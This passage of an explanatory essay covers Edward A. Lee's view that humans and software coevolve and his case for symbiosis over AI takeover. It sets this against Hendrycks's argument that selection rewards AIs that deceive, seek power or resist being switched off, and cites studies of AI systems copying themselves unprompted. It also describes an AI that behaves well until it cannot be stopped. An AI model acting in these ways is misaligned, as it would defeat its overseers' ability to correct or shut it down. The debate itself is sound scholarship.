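# Edward A. Lee on the coevolution of humans and machines, and his case against AI takeover stories

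## Who Edward A. Lee is, and why he says software evolves

Edward Ashford Lee is an American computer scientist and electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2017 he has argued, in two books for general readers and in essays and talks, that people and digital technology evolve together. He calls this coevolution, meaning that each shapes the other through variation and selection, and no one fully controls the result. The idea bears on artificial intelligence because the best-known warnings about AI describe machines that escape human control and push people aside. Lee thinks this is unlikely and expects people and machines to become more dependent on each other instead.

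### Career and general books

Lee graduated from Yale in 1979 and worked on data communication at Bell Labs in New Jersey until 1982, earning a master's degree at MIT during that time. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 1986 and joined the faculty the same year. His field is cyber-physical systems, which join software and networks to physical processes, as in a car or a power grid. His biography on AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* page for its 2026 conference says he focuses on deterministic models, which allow exactly one behaviour for a given initial state and inputs. He led the development of two open-source packages, Ptolemy and Lingua Franca. Ptolemy lets engineers model and simulate systems made of unlike parts. Lingua Franca is a language for coordinating programs, often across several machines, and it attaches logical timestamps to events so that the programs handle them in a predictable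 order. Lee retired from teaching in 2018, but the *Edward A. Lee* page in the dblp bibliography lists papers on Lingua Franca as late as 2025.

This background is unexpected for someone who thinks engineers have little control over technology. Lee dates his turn toward such questions to around 2015. In an interview recorded at the 2023 AISoLA conference and published as *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee* (Lee and Steffen, 2025), he describes two lines of work, one technical and one on technology and society. He calls the second a "transformative learning experience" that pushed him into other disciplines. It led to two books, *Plato and the Nerd* (2017) and *The Coevolution* (2020), both now free to read.

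*Plato and the Nerd* is largely a defence of engineering as creative work. According to the publisher's description, reprinted in The Living Library's *Plato and the Nerd. The Creative Partnership of Humans and Technology*, digital technology is an unsurpassed creative medium for its makers because imagination now seems to limit them more than physics does. According to the summary on the book's website, Plato and the Nerd, people who aim to reproduce human thinking in a machine vastly underestimate what computers could do. Lee prefers a partnership between humans and technology, and the abstract for a talk he gave in Sweden, Mälardalen University's *Symbiosis or Annihilation* (2018), attributes technology's real power to that partnership rather than to replacing humans.

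Lee brings up coevolution in the ninth chapter of that 2017 book, which treats the engineer as a creative author. *The Coevolution* is entirely about the idea and gives engineers a smaller role, as a source of mutations. Lee reconciles the two views by calling programmers facilitators as much as inventors, who are still creative but lose most of their control over what happens next.

### The fears Lee answers

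Lee began publishing on this subject at a time of public alarm about AI. He opened a September 2017 essay on the Plato and the Nerd site with two remarks then in the news, Vladimir Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world and Elon Musk's claim that AI is an existential threat. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2022), Lee names the books behind the fear that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people: James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017).

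Three terms recur in this debate. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people in practically every kind of thinking. The singularity is a supposed point at which self-improving machines make progress too fast for people to follow or steer. A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. A superintelligence or a takeover might happen without a singularity, but the familiar story combines all three. In that story, a machine improves itself, each improvement speeds up the next, and by the time anyone wants to intervene, it is too late.

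Lee's first quarrel is with something that the story and the usual reassurances share, namely the assumption that people were steering to begin with.

### Digital creationism and the alternative

Lee calls this assumption digital creationism. In *The Coevolution*, on Rorotoko, a website where authors present their books, he defines it as the idea that technology results from top-down intelligent design, in which every aspect comes from a human creator's deliberate decision. He held this view for most of four decades of writing software. He now compares it to a shopper's pride in a bag of groceries. The shopper carried the bag home, but farmers, hauliers, road builders and a whole economic system did nearly everything else.

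Lee directs his argument against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, though he agrees with him on most other points. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett argued that minds, languages and cultures came out of a Darwinian process, but he treated software as a standard case of the opposite, top-down intelligent design. His example was an elevator controller, in which an engineer has imposed every behaviour. Lee replied in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2018. He objected that an elevator controller is a simple program, and that it is much harder to point to the mind that designed Wikipedia, a banking system or a smartphone.

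In that article, Lee means evolution in Darwin's sense, which concerns populations and depends on procreation, mutation and survival. This is a stronger claim than the word usually carries in software engineering, where it has long meant the gradual change of a single large program. For Lee, the individual is a running program or set of programs. A "technospecies" is a collection of programs that can interbreed, as when a programmer combines downloaded JavaScript modules into a new one.

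In Lee's account, variation in software comes from reusing code. In a 2020 interview for the FUTURES Podcast, *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, he points out that no working programmer starts from scratch. Programmers combine code from the sharing site GitHub, answers on the forum Stack Overflow and the libraries that come with a programming language, and they write only a rather small part of the result by hand. Lee calls the recombined chunks the "codeome", and he likens the programmer to a virus that splices DNA from one bacterium into another. In slides for a Vienna summer school, Lee (2022), *Are We In Control?*, he labels the process "horizontal code transfer", after the horizontal gene transfer of microbiology.

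Lee needs this comparison because the older picture of mutation fits software badly. He had thought of mutation as random damage to DNA, from alpha particles for instance, and nobody improves a program by damaging it at random. Reading biology changed his view. He says bacteria become resistant to antibiotics too quickly for random damage to explain. The biologist Lynn Margulis had also won respect for the theory of endosymbiosis, which holds that the complex cells of plants and animals arose when one microbe swallowed another and kept it as a working part. Variation in nature can therefore also arrive in large pieces that already function, as it does in software when a programmer imports a library.

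In Lee's account, programmers make the mutations in software, but their tools heavily guide them. Programming languages, editors that flag mistakes as you type, forums and search engines all suggest some solutions and make others hard to think of. In *Are We Losing Control?* he writes that these tools affect the outcome more than all of the engineers' deliberate decisions.

Users, markets and the surrounding culture determine which software survives. Most software dies, including most of Lee's own, which sits in backup storage and never runs. Thousands of programs once did much the same thing as Facebook, he says, and nearly all of them went extinct. Fitness here means "procreative prowess", a phrase he takes from Dennett, and the ability to spread matters more than technical excellence. A successful program earns its makers an income, which pays for more copies and further development. Software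 also competes for limited human attention.

Programs that survive pass on their traits when other people copy their code. Some end up in libraries, and some become development tools that shape how the next programmers think. Lee said in 2020 that this had raised his own productivity by orders of magnitude in ten years. In response to fears that machines would one day write their own programs, he said that machines were already teaching humans to program.

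That reply is now dated. The Stanford computer scientist David Dill, in the abstract of his talk for the 2026 AISoLA meeting, describes coding as a task at which AI agents excel. When agents write the variants, the programmer mostly chooses among them. Lee's scheme allows for this because it doesn't require a human mutator, but he built much of his case around a human writing the code.

### The boats of Brittany

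Lee's favourite illustration of selection without a designer is a passage about fishing boats in Brittany by the French philosopher Émile-Auguste Chartier, who wrote as Alain. "Every boat is copied from another boat", Alain observed. A badly made one sinks after a voyage or two and nobody copies it, so one could say "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Lee found the passage in Dennett, who was quoting it from two other authors, and used it to argue against Dennett's view of software. In the 2018 article, he suggests that teenagers perhaps fashioned Snapchat more than software engineers did, and elsewhere he says the same about Facebook.

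The comparison illustrates selection well, but it leaves out half of the thesis because a boat does not change the sea. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, and this feedback makes the process a coevolution. Lee includes this effect in his 2022 slides, which say that users form the sea on which technology sails "but technology shapes this sea". The feedback also makes it harder to say who is responsible. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee writes that a quite different design might have emerged if people had been happy to pay for social networking, so he assigns users some of the blame for the one they got.

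### Wikipedia as a living digital being

Lee also proposes that some software resembles a living thing. He calls such software a "living digital being", meaning a running process that reacts, persists and spreads. His usual example is Wikipedia. *Living Digital Beings* was his working title for the 2020 book until the publisher objected that the term was silly. He pledged the book's royalties to Wikipedia's parent foundation.

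Lee lists several features that Wikipedia shares with living things. It reacts to stimuli, which are the requests and edits that arrive over the network. It has persisted through hundreds of server replacements, including that of the single server on which it started in 2001, much as a person outlasts their cells. It reproduces, in that many other wikis descend from it and inherit traits through shared code. It even has a kind of homeostasis, the maintenance of stable internal conditions, because computer-controlled air conditioning keeps its server rooms at an even temperature. Elsewhere, Lee adds nourishment (electricity) and self-repair (the automatic detection of vandalism).

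Some of these comparisons are better than others. Vandalism detection is a real case of a system that preserves its own order. The air conditioning belongs to a building that people built and maintain, so calling it Wikipedia's homeostasis is a stretch. Reproduction happens only when somebody decides to start a new wiki. Organisms actively maintain themselves as individuals, but people do most of that work for software. Lee acknowledges this dependence, writing that machines reproduce "mostly with our help, for now".

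Lee claims little originality for these ideas. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for ideas and habits that spread and mutate in human culture, and Dennett developed the theory. Lee adds software as another kind of replicator, and a better candidate than memes, because a running program can carry on for a while without anyone's help. His first inspiration was the historian of science George Dyson, who describes in *Turing's Cathedral* a visit to a Google data centre where the machines seemed to be nurturing the people who tended them. Lee took the idea of technology as a new kingdom of life from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, but narrowed it. Kelly includes even musical instruments, while Lee excludes them because he regards life as a process, which a running program might be.

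The evolutionary argument works without this second claim. Alain's boats vary, get copied and sink, but nobody thinks they are alive. Describing software as a living being adds a picture of how people relate to it, as something they live alongside, like the bacteria in their gut.

### How well the analogy holds

Programmers look ahead when they change software. One who adds a search box to a website, for example, wants visitors to find things. In Darwin's scheme, by contrast, variants arise without regard to their use, and the environment removes most of them afterwards. Horizontal gene transfer involves no foresight either, because a virus carries useful and useless genes alike.

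Lee answers that "facilitated evolution is still evolution". In the Communications of the ACM article, he uses predators as an example. Some 540 million years ago, a very large number of animal species appeared within about 20 million years. Andrew Parker's theory is that this happened because eyes evolved, which made hunting possible. Predators sped up the evolution of other species by killing many of their members, just as the sea "kills" boats. This example doesn't really answer the objection, because predators select among variants but don't create them. Lee's 2017 essay has better examples from animal and plant husbandry, including wheat, corn, chickens, cows and dogs. Breeders act with a purpose, but the process that produced dogs is still evolution.

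Even so, a programmer writes the variants, whereas a breeder waits for them to turn up and then picks among them. Gene editing would be a closer parallel, and few people would describe an edited crop simply as a product of evolution. Lee grants much of this. He says programmers mix husbandry and predation with some top-down design, and he accepts that some safety-critical software, such as that in elevators and aircraft, is designed in the way Dennett described. The dispute is then about the relative roles of selection and design. In the abstract of an April 2020 blog post, *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines*, Lee (2020) writes that natural selection plays "at least as big a role" as design, but it is hard to see how either role could be measured.

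The analogy is most convincing for whole populations of programs. Engineers can often predict what ordinary code will do when it runs. They are much worse at predicting whether a hundred million people will adopt it, and because adoption decides which code gets copied, their changes are nearly blind in that respect. Lee's own example of the browser wars fits less well, because one company planned the selection. As he tells it in Plato and the Nerd's *top down intelligent design*, Microsoft began around 1995 to build Internet Explorer into every copy of Windows, free of charge, to kill off competing browsers. Few browser species survive today.

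Another objection is that words such as "living" and "nourishment" humanise machines, which many sceptics of AI warn against. Lee replies that the metaphor need only be useful. He tells the FUTURES Podcast that one should not push it too far, and in Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), a summary of the book, he adds that calling machines living does not assign them rights or agency. He also included the opposing case in the book. In a guide to *The Coevolution*, Lee (2020) recommends chapters 2 and 7 to readers who want an argument, because the two conflict. Chapter 2 describes ways in which digital technology resembles living things, while chapter 7 presents the case that machines will never resemble people because they are made of the wrong stuff.

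This is a fair defence of a metaphor, but Lee does not always present software evolution as a metaphor. In 2018 he wrote that the evolution of memes is "more of an analogy", whereas he thought Darwin's theory applied more directly to software. On his closing slide in 2022, he described machines as developing "an autonomous agency". A literal theory has to meet a different standard from a useful comparison, and ought to make predictions that a rival theory does not.

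In *Real artificial life*, the computer scientist David Ackley suggests that models from the life sciences could help explain and predict future computing systems. Lee mostly offers explanations, but his account implies some predictions. One is that a technology's success should track its ability to spread more closely than its technical quality. Another is that good intentions should not be enough. In the abstract of a later book chapter, also called *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee holds that even if every design decision were ethical, this would give little assurance against bad outcomes. The main lesson he draws for regulation is that laws aimed only at the makers of technology will disappoint.

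Someone who believes in design could accept all of that. An economist expects inferior products to win when everyone's friends already use them, and expects side effects that no engineer intended. Few people would defend digital creationism in Lee's strict form, with a conscious decision behind every feature, so refuting it does not establish much. The more distinctive prediction is that features that help software spread will accumulate even when nobody wants them. Lee's example is addictive social media, which he attributes to selection rather than to a plan by engineers or executives. The example does not clearly separate the two explanations, because a company that earns money from attention has a strong reason to pursue it on purpose.

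Large language models look like better evidence that software evolves, but their unexpected abilities do not by themselves show a Darwinian process. Those abilities "surprised nearly everybody in the field", Lee says in the interview with Lee and Steffen, and he marvels that logical reasoning emerged from training a machine to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. No engineer wrote that ability in, and the surprise shows that builders can fail to foresee what they build. Lee had already said of deep learning in 2017 that people design a program's structure while its behaviour evolves. But training adjusts a single program towards a target that its developers have set, and by Lee's own 2018 definition, evolution happens to populations.

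Lee writes in the Rorotoko essay that people who fear losing control of AI "will not be reassured" by the possibility that they never really had control. A process with nobody in charge could lead to a partnership between humans and machines, or to one dispensing with the other. Lee needs a further argument to say which is more likely.

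## Why Lee expects symbiosis and not takeover

Lee's reason for expecting a partnership comes from biology. Biologists call a close relationship between two kinds of organism a symbiosis, and they call it obligate when neither can live without the other. In Rorotoko, Lee writes that human culture and technology "may be nearing a point of obligate symbiosis". He makes the case in pieces, across essays and interviews, and it comes to roughly this:

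1. Machines depend on people, who build, maintain and spread them.
2. People depend on machines.
3. A living thing that destroys what it depends on tends to die out.
4. People suppress variants of software that harm them.
5. Mutual dependence is therefore more likely to deepen than to end.

To show how much people need machines, Lee asked listeners of the FUTURES Podcast in 2020 to imagine switching off every computer. He expected mass starvation and far more deaths than the coronavirus would cause. Machines need people too, since they would not progress very quickly if people stopped working on them. Lee also used the pandemic to illustrate the third premise. Some earlier viruses killed their hosts so fast that they spread poorly, while the coronavirus left most of its hosts alive and spread further. His example of suppression is WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks files and demands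 payment) that spread in 2017. People protected their machines against it, which Lee likens to giving the machines antibodies.

### Harm as illness

Lee compares machines to the bacteria in the human gut. He said in 2020 that one person was far more complex than all the world's computers, just as the host is far more complex than its bacteria. Yet someone who loses too many gut bacteria to antibiotics can become very ill or die. The bacteria also produce proteins that release hormones and make people crave the food the bacteria need. They do this without any plan, because evolution favoured bacteria that had this effect. Lee thinks social media creates cravings in the same way.

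Lee therefore wants people to treat the harm technology does as an illness in a relationship that usually works. He says the "doomsday books" instead describe a war with an alien species. The difference matters in practice because an illness has causes on both sides and a doctor can intervene at several points. But illnesses can kill, and Lee describes his own picture as "no less scary" than an invasion.

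### His replies to the superintelligence story

Lee also disputes that machines will outstrip people altogether. In his 2017 essay on Plato and the Nerd, he argues that intelligence has many facets. Machines already beat people at some of them, such as storing and finding information, but he saw "scant reason to believe" that they would beat people at all of them, because he doubted that brains are digital and because evolution had refined human thinking over millions of years, an advantage he called "probably temporary".

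This reply is weaker than it seems, because a takeover would require machines to be better only at whatever gaining control requires, not at everything. In Lee's own example, gut bacteria change people's behaviour without any intelligence.

Lee answers stories of runaway self-improvement by arguing that tools already "teach" programmers. If he is right, people and software have been in a loop of producing better software for years. That is less reassuring if people do not remain part of the loop.

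Lee calls it "certainly a possibility" that machines will stop needing people, which would make people the parasites, though he thinks this "pretty unlikely". In a 2017 essay, he warns that rapid coevolution is "extremely dangerous to individuals" because rapid evolution involves a lot of death, and he expects entire careers to die out. He is more afraid of people than of machines, since people can deliberately build technology to destroy. In the same essay, he says symbiosis is more likely than annihilation if people focus on "nurturing codependence".

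### How much machines still need people

Machines' dependence on people has changed a great deal since Lee wrote. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in an October 2026 stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the French trade site LeMagIT took the headline of *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) from that filing. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

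AI has not sped up research as much as its share of the code might suggest. Anthropic said in its August risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. People also still choose what to work on. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Anthropic showed its models real research sessions from just before a researcher took a wrong turn. The newest model chose a better next step 64% of the time, against 51% for a model from November 2025. The test favours the model because the human had gone wrong in every session. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown it could judge which problems matter most.

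People also make the chips, run the power stations and pay for both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Machines will probably need this human labour for longer than they need human programmers.

However, Lee's argument holds only if the dependence lasts, and companies are working to reduce it. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. In Lee's theory, this sort of competition drives technology, and here it rewards companies for taking people out of the process.

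People depend on machines, and this protects the machines from being shut down. For example, nobody will shut down a system if doing so would cause a famine.

### Parasites, cancers and a single host

Evolution produces many relationships that stay harmful. A parasite can badly harm its host as long as it reaches the next host first. Smallpox killed a large share of the people it infected and still lasted for centuries.

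The biologist Paul Rainey gives a closer parallel to technology, because the new lineage starts inside its host (*Autogenic transitions in individuality*, 2026). In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have escaped the body that produced them and spread from animal to animal. They now evolve as separate lineages, at their hosts' expense. Rainey also describes microbes in which similar rogue cells became part of a new, cooperative life cycle, so conflict is not inevitable either.

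Lee's third premise has a further weakness. He says that when one partner destroys another it depends on, "they're both going to die out", or at least one of them will. That is a prediction about which relationships survive in the long run, and it gives little reason to expect the host to survive. Natural selection removes deadly viruses when they run out of victims, but this works because there are many hosts and many outbreaks, whereas there is only one humanity. Lee's premise would hold even if an AI destroyed humanity and then failed for lack of electricity.

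Suppression also has limits. In his May 2026 Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that reproduce. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. WannaCry was also easy to notice because it demanded money, and people would find it harder to suppress software whose harm they had not noticed.

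### Does natural selection favour the machines?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety starts from a position close to Lee's but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that although people oversee AI development, selection may determine which systems companies keep and copy. Natural selection needs variation, traits that carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well variants spread. He thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions.

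Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. If one company instructs its AI never to break the law and a rival instructs its AI not to get caught breaking it, the rival's system has more options and will sometimes succeed where the law-abiding one cannot. An AI that is hard to switch off, perhaps because it has worked its way into power grids or financial systems, will likewise outlast one that is easy to switch off. He expects competition to reward deception and the pursuit of power, even if no company wants either.

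Lee's hope rests on something like what biologists call reciprocity, in which each party helps the other because it expects help in return. Hendrycks replies that this lasts only as long as humans can benefit AIs. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer them, and AIs might likewise cooperate among themselves and leave people out. He rejects two other routes to cooperation for similar reasons. Animals often make sacrifices for their relatives, but AIs are much more like one another than like people. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a mixed group of humans and AIs would beat a group of AIs only if the humans added something.

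Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich find this case unconvincing. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they argue that what matters is who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. This process meets the formal conditions for natural selection but produces the opposite of selfishness. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition need not make a technology more dangerous, and cite aviation, where airlines compete partly on safety.

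Boudry and Friederich caution that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources.

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry accepted the distinction in his Quillette essay but thought the ecosystem scenario was further off than they suggested. In July, the three replied in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests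 of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, or broke into other computers to do so, but acknowledged that this is not yet evolution.

Lee could borrow the domestication argument, since he compares programmers to breeders. But it reassures only to the extent that people control which systems multiply, and Lee's main thesis is that they control much less than they think. That thesis, if true, strengthens Hendrycks's argument. If Boudry and Friederich are right, people are safer because they have the control that Lee plays down.

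### Symbiosis with people in the lesser role

Symbiosis may not rule out takeover. Lee admires the theory that complex cells began when one microbe absorbed another, but Rainey uses the same event as a warning. One microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. Rainey argues that if humans and AI merged into a single evolving unit, humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, despite having created AI.

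For this to happen, the combination of human and AI would have to reproduce and pass on its traits as a unit. Today's language models do not do this, and Rainey calls his analysis speculative. He suggests it might begin with a company that stores its routines and decision-making in an AI system, copies the system into new businesses and recruits people to work under it. Those businesses would tend to keep the people who complied. This arrangement would satisfy Lee's premises about mutual dependence, but people might still have lost control of their future.

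The 2023 Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two AI-run states in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and may eventually dispense with its people. The article advises humans to stay economically relevant, which is close to Lee's advice to nurture codependence. It also notes that bacteria persisted after animals evolved, so people might keep a niche even if machines did not need them.

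Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, discussed symbiosis at a two-day meeting in September 2026 and asked whether the merging of organisms is a useful way to think about people and AI. One organiser, James Evans, calls it "a promising way of thinking" in the institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, and the group plans a position paper. The group has not reported that symbiosis is likely. Google paid for part of the meeting and employs two of its four organisers.

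### A system that came out of training

Many warnings about takeover concern a system that acquires goals in training, without natural selection, and then seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside because their subject is Darwinian evolution. They also set aside the case of an AI that hides its aims, unless its selfishness builds up over many generations.

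Most of Lee's argument does not apply to these cases either. Natural selection removes harmful variants over many generations, but a single system might need to succeed only once. Unlike a virus, which cannot anticipate a vaccine, a system that can plan might behave well until people could no longer stop it.

Part of Lee's argument applies however an AI acquired its goals, because any AI that disabled humanity today would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. A system that understood this would have a reason to wait or cooperate, but that reason weakens as machines take over their own maintenance.

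### "We never had control"

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee answers "no", because people never had control and "can't lose what we don't have". He finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. He also doubts that steering is the right metaphor, since every turn changes the roads ahead.

This treats control as all or nothing. People who fear a takeover usually mean a more limited kind of control, such as being able to switch a system off, correct it or decide against building the next one. Lee grants that people still have "a modicum of control". That control can shrink, and the nudging he recommends depends on it.

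Lee uses "nudging" to mean pushing technology and culture in a better direction with incentives and penalties. Because technology and its users shape each other, he thinks governments can intervene at any point in the loop, regulating how people use a technology as well as how companies make and sell it. He thinks privacy laws have mostly produced fine print and pop-ups because they try to change only the companies, while users keep giving their privacy away. He would teach people more about how technology affects them. His example is the phone game Pokémon GO, whose maker says it carries no advertising, but shops pay to have a Pokémon placed nearby, which draws players to them.

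Lee expects less from several popular remedies. He writes that banning particular technologies will not work and that breaking up monopolies could make things worse by speeding up mutation. He does not think teaching ethics to engineers would be enough. He also doubts that putting a human in the loop to approve a machine's decisions necessarily helps, because machines already influence what people decide. This doubt is reasonable, but it undermines his fourth premise, because if machines can influence the people who approve their decisions, they can also influence the people who are supposed to suppress harmful software.

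Lee's proposals suit social media, with its millions of users, better than they suit an AI company using its own model to build the next one. Teaching the public about technology would do little in the second case, but rules about use could still apply, and Anthropic has tried one. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

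Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay in December and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

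The estimate fits Lee's view that even a powerful company can only nudge. However, it comes from a model and counts only time, and six weeks of safety work could be worth more than the days gained. The delay also applies to only one stage of work at one company, while Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will not take on most of the work of slowing AI development unless the whole industry does. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company does want a slowdown or pause to be possible, so that society and alignment research can catch up. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an agreement among them could achieve much more than one company's delay. Fishing boats and social networks had no small group of makers who could agree to stop.

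## Whether minds and information are digital

Lee doubts that machines will outdo people at everything, partly because of his view of minds. Many of his colleagues in computer science assume that thinking is a kind of computation and that a powerful enough computer could therefore do it. Lee thinks they have misread the theory they learned as students.

### Turing machines

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. On the FUTURES Podcast, Lee listed three properties of such machines. They are algorithmic, meaning they proceed in separate steps. Their data are digital, so every value comes from a list of distinct possibilities. They also terminate, since a run that never stops gives no answer. He joked that people share only the last property, because "we all terminate".

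Turing showed that one such machine, the universal Turing machine, can carry out the program of any other. An ordinary computer can do the same, given enough time and memory. Popular writers often shorten the name to "universal machine" and conclude that a computer can imitate any machine. Lee objects that it can imitate only other Turing machines. An old thermostat, with a metal strip that bends as it warms, doesn't operate in steps or use symbols. A computer can simulate it, but only approximately, and for some physical systems the approximation becomes very inaccurate. Weather equations, for example, are chaotic, so tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless.

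Lee (2022) added a fourth property in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*. A Turing computation is non-interactive, because it has all its inputs at the start and its outputs cannot affect them. He illustrated this with cruise control, an example from the computer scientist Peter Wegner. A real cruise control measures the car's speed, adjusts the throttle and measures again. To control the speed without interaction on a two-hour trip, a computer would need data on every hill, the weight of the passengers and luggage, and how the car responds to the throttle. It would then have to calculate 72,000 throttle settings in advance, one for each tenth of a second.

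The fourth property weakens the contrast between minds and machines. A laptop that waits for its user to type is not a Turing computation by this definition, and neither is an AI agent that runs a program and reads the error message. Lee accepts this and describes deep neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, as interactive and "not fundamentally algorithmic", although in 2020 he said that computers are all Turing machines. If he is right in the later paper, machines may still be able to do what minds do, even if minds are not Turing computations. The remaining difference is that today's computers are digital.

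### The case against dataism

Lee uses the historian Yuval Noah Harari's word "dataism" for the belief that thinking is fundamentally digital computation. He is willing to assume that the brain is a machine, and he believes that a mind consists of information, but he denies that the machine must be a computer or that the information must be digital.

Dataists point out that neurons fire in discrete pulses. In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as logic gates, and in the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that different materials could support the same mental states. If so, silicon that reproduced the brain's logic would reproduce its thinking. Lee replies that this ignores timing, which neuroscientists know is important to how neurons work. His reply counts against the logic-gate model, but a computer can record when each pulse occurs, much as Lee's computer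 language Lingua Franca attaches timestamps to events. Lee would need to show that thinking depends on differences in timing too fine for any digital record.

Another argument for dataism starts from DNA, which is a digital code. Lee puts the content of human DNA at about two gigabytes, a thousandth of what his laptop held in 2020. He calls the conclusion that a person amounts to two gigabytes of data the "DNA fallacy". Biologists who hope to recreate the woolly mammoth plan to splice mammoth DNA into an elephant's cell and have an elephant carry the pregnancy. The cell and the womb also carry information, as does the unbroken chain of living processes that led to them over some four billion years. Lee is right that the size of the genome does not limit how much information a person contains, but the information outside the genome might also be digital.

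In "Are Real Numbers Real," part of *Plato and the Nerd* (2017), Lee adds that children do not inherit their parents' minds, which would make sense if no finite number of bits could encode a mind. A simpler explanation is that DNA does not pass on all the finite information parents have. For example, it does not pass on the text of their books, though each book has a finite number of letters.

### What a noisy channel can carry

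Lee's main argument comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication. In *From the Analog to the Digital*, the physicist Lloyd credits that paper with introducing the word "bit" to scientists and the public. Lee defines information as the "resolution of alternatives". One toss of a fair coin provides one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten provides only 0.47 bits per toss on average, because the result is less surprising.

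Shannon worked out how much information can pass through a channel that adds random noise. For the standard kind of noise, called Gaussian, the limit is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the channel passes) in hertz, and S and N are the signal power and noise power. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 Hz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits per second. Making the signal a million times as strong as the noise would only double that. The capacity becomes infinite only if the noise disappears.

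Lee treats a measurement as a channel from the thing measured to the observer. Every instrument has some noise, so every measurement yields a finite number of bits. To refute the claim that a mind contains only finitely many bits, an experimenter would have to detect something in it that no finite string of bits could represent, and a noisy measurement cannot do that. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a hypothesis is scientific only if observation could refute it. Lee concludes that, by this standard, people who believe minds are digital do so on faith.

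He says the same of digital physics, the view that the universe is fundamentally discrete. *Pancomputationalism* (2025) traces it to the physicist John Wheeler's slogan "It from Bit" and lists Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram among those who developed it. A particular digital theory could still fail a test. For example, a theory that places space on a grid might predict effects that physicists could look for, but failing to find them would rule out only that grid.

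The argument bears on mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. Any scan would be a noisy channel and could deliver only finitely many bits, so a mind that held more information than that would lose some of it. Lee does not claim that uploading must fail, but he says that nobody, except perhaps the person uploaded, could ever know whether it had worked. The copy might have the person's memories and sense of humor, and friends would still be unable to tell whether it was the same person.

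However, if no measurement can refute the claim that minds are digital, none can confirm the view Lee favors, that they are not. He admitted in his September 2017 essay on Plato and the Nerd that nobody can settle whether human thinking uses non-digital processes. Yet he also called natural processes such as those in the brain "very likely capable of functions that no computer, as conceived today, can replicate". He argues from plausibility. He thinks nature is unlikely to be limited to what digital computers do, and he points out that discrete models of physics can be far more complicated than continuous ones.

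### Noise in the brain and limits from physics

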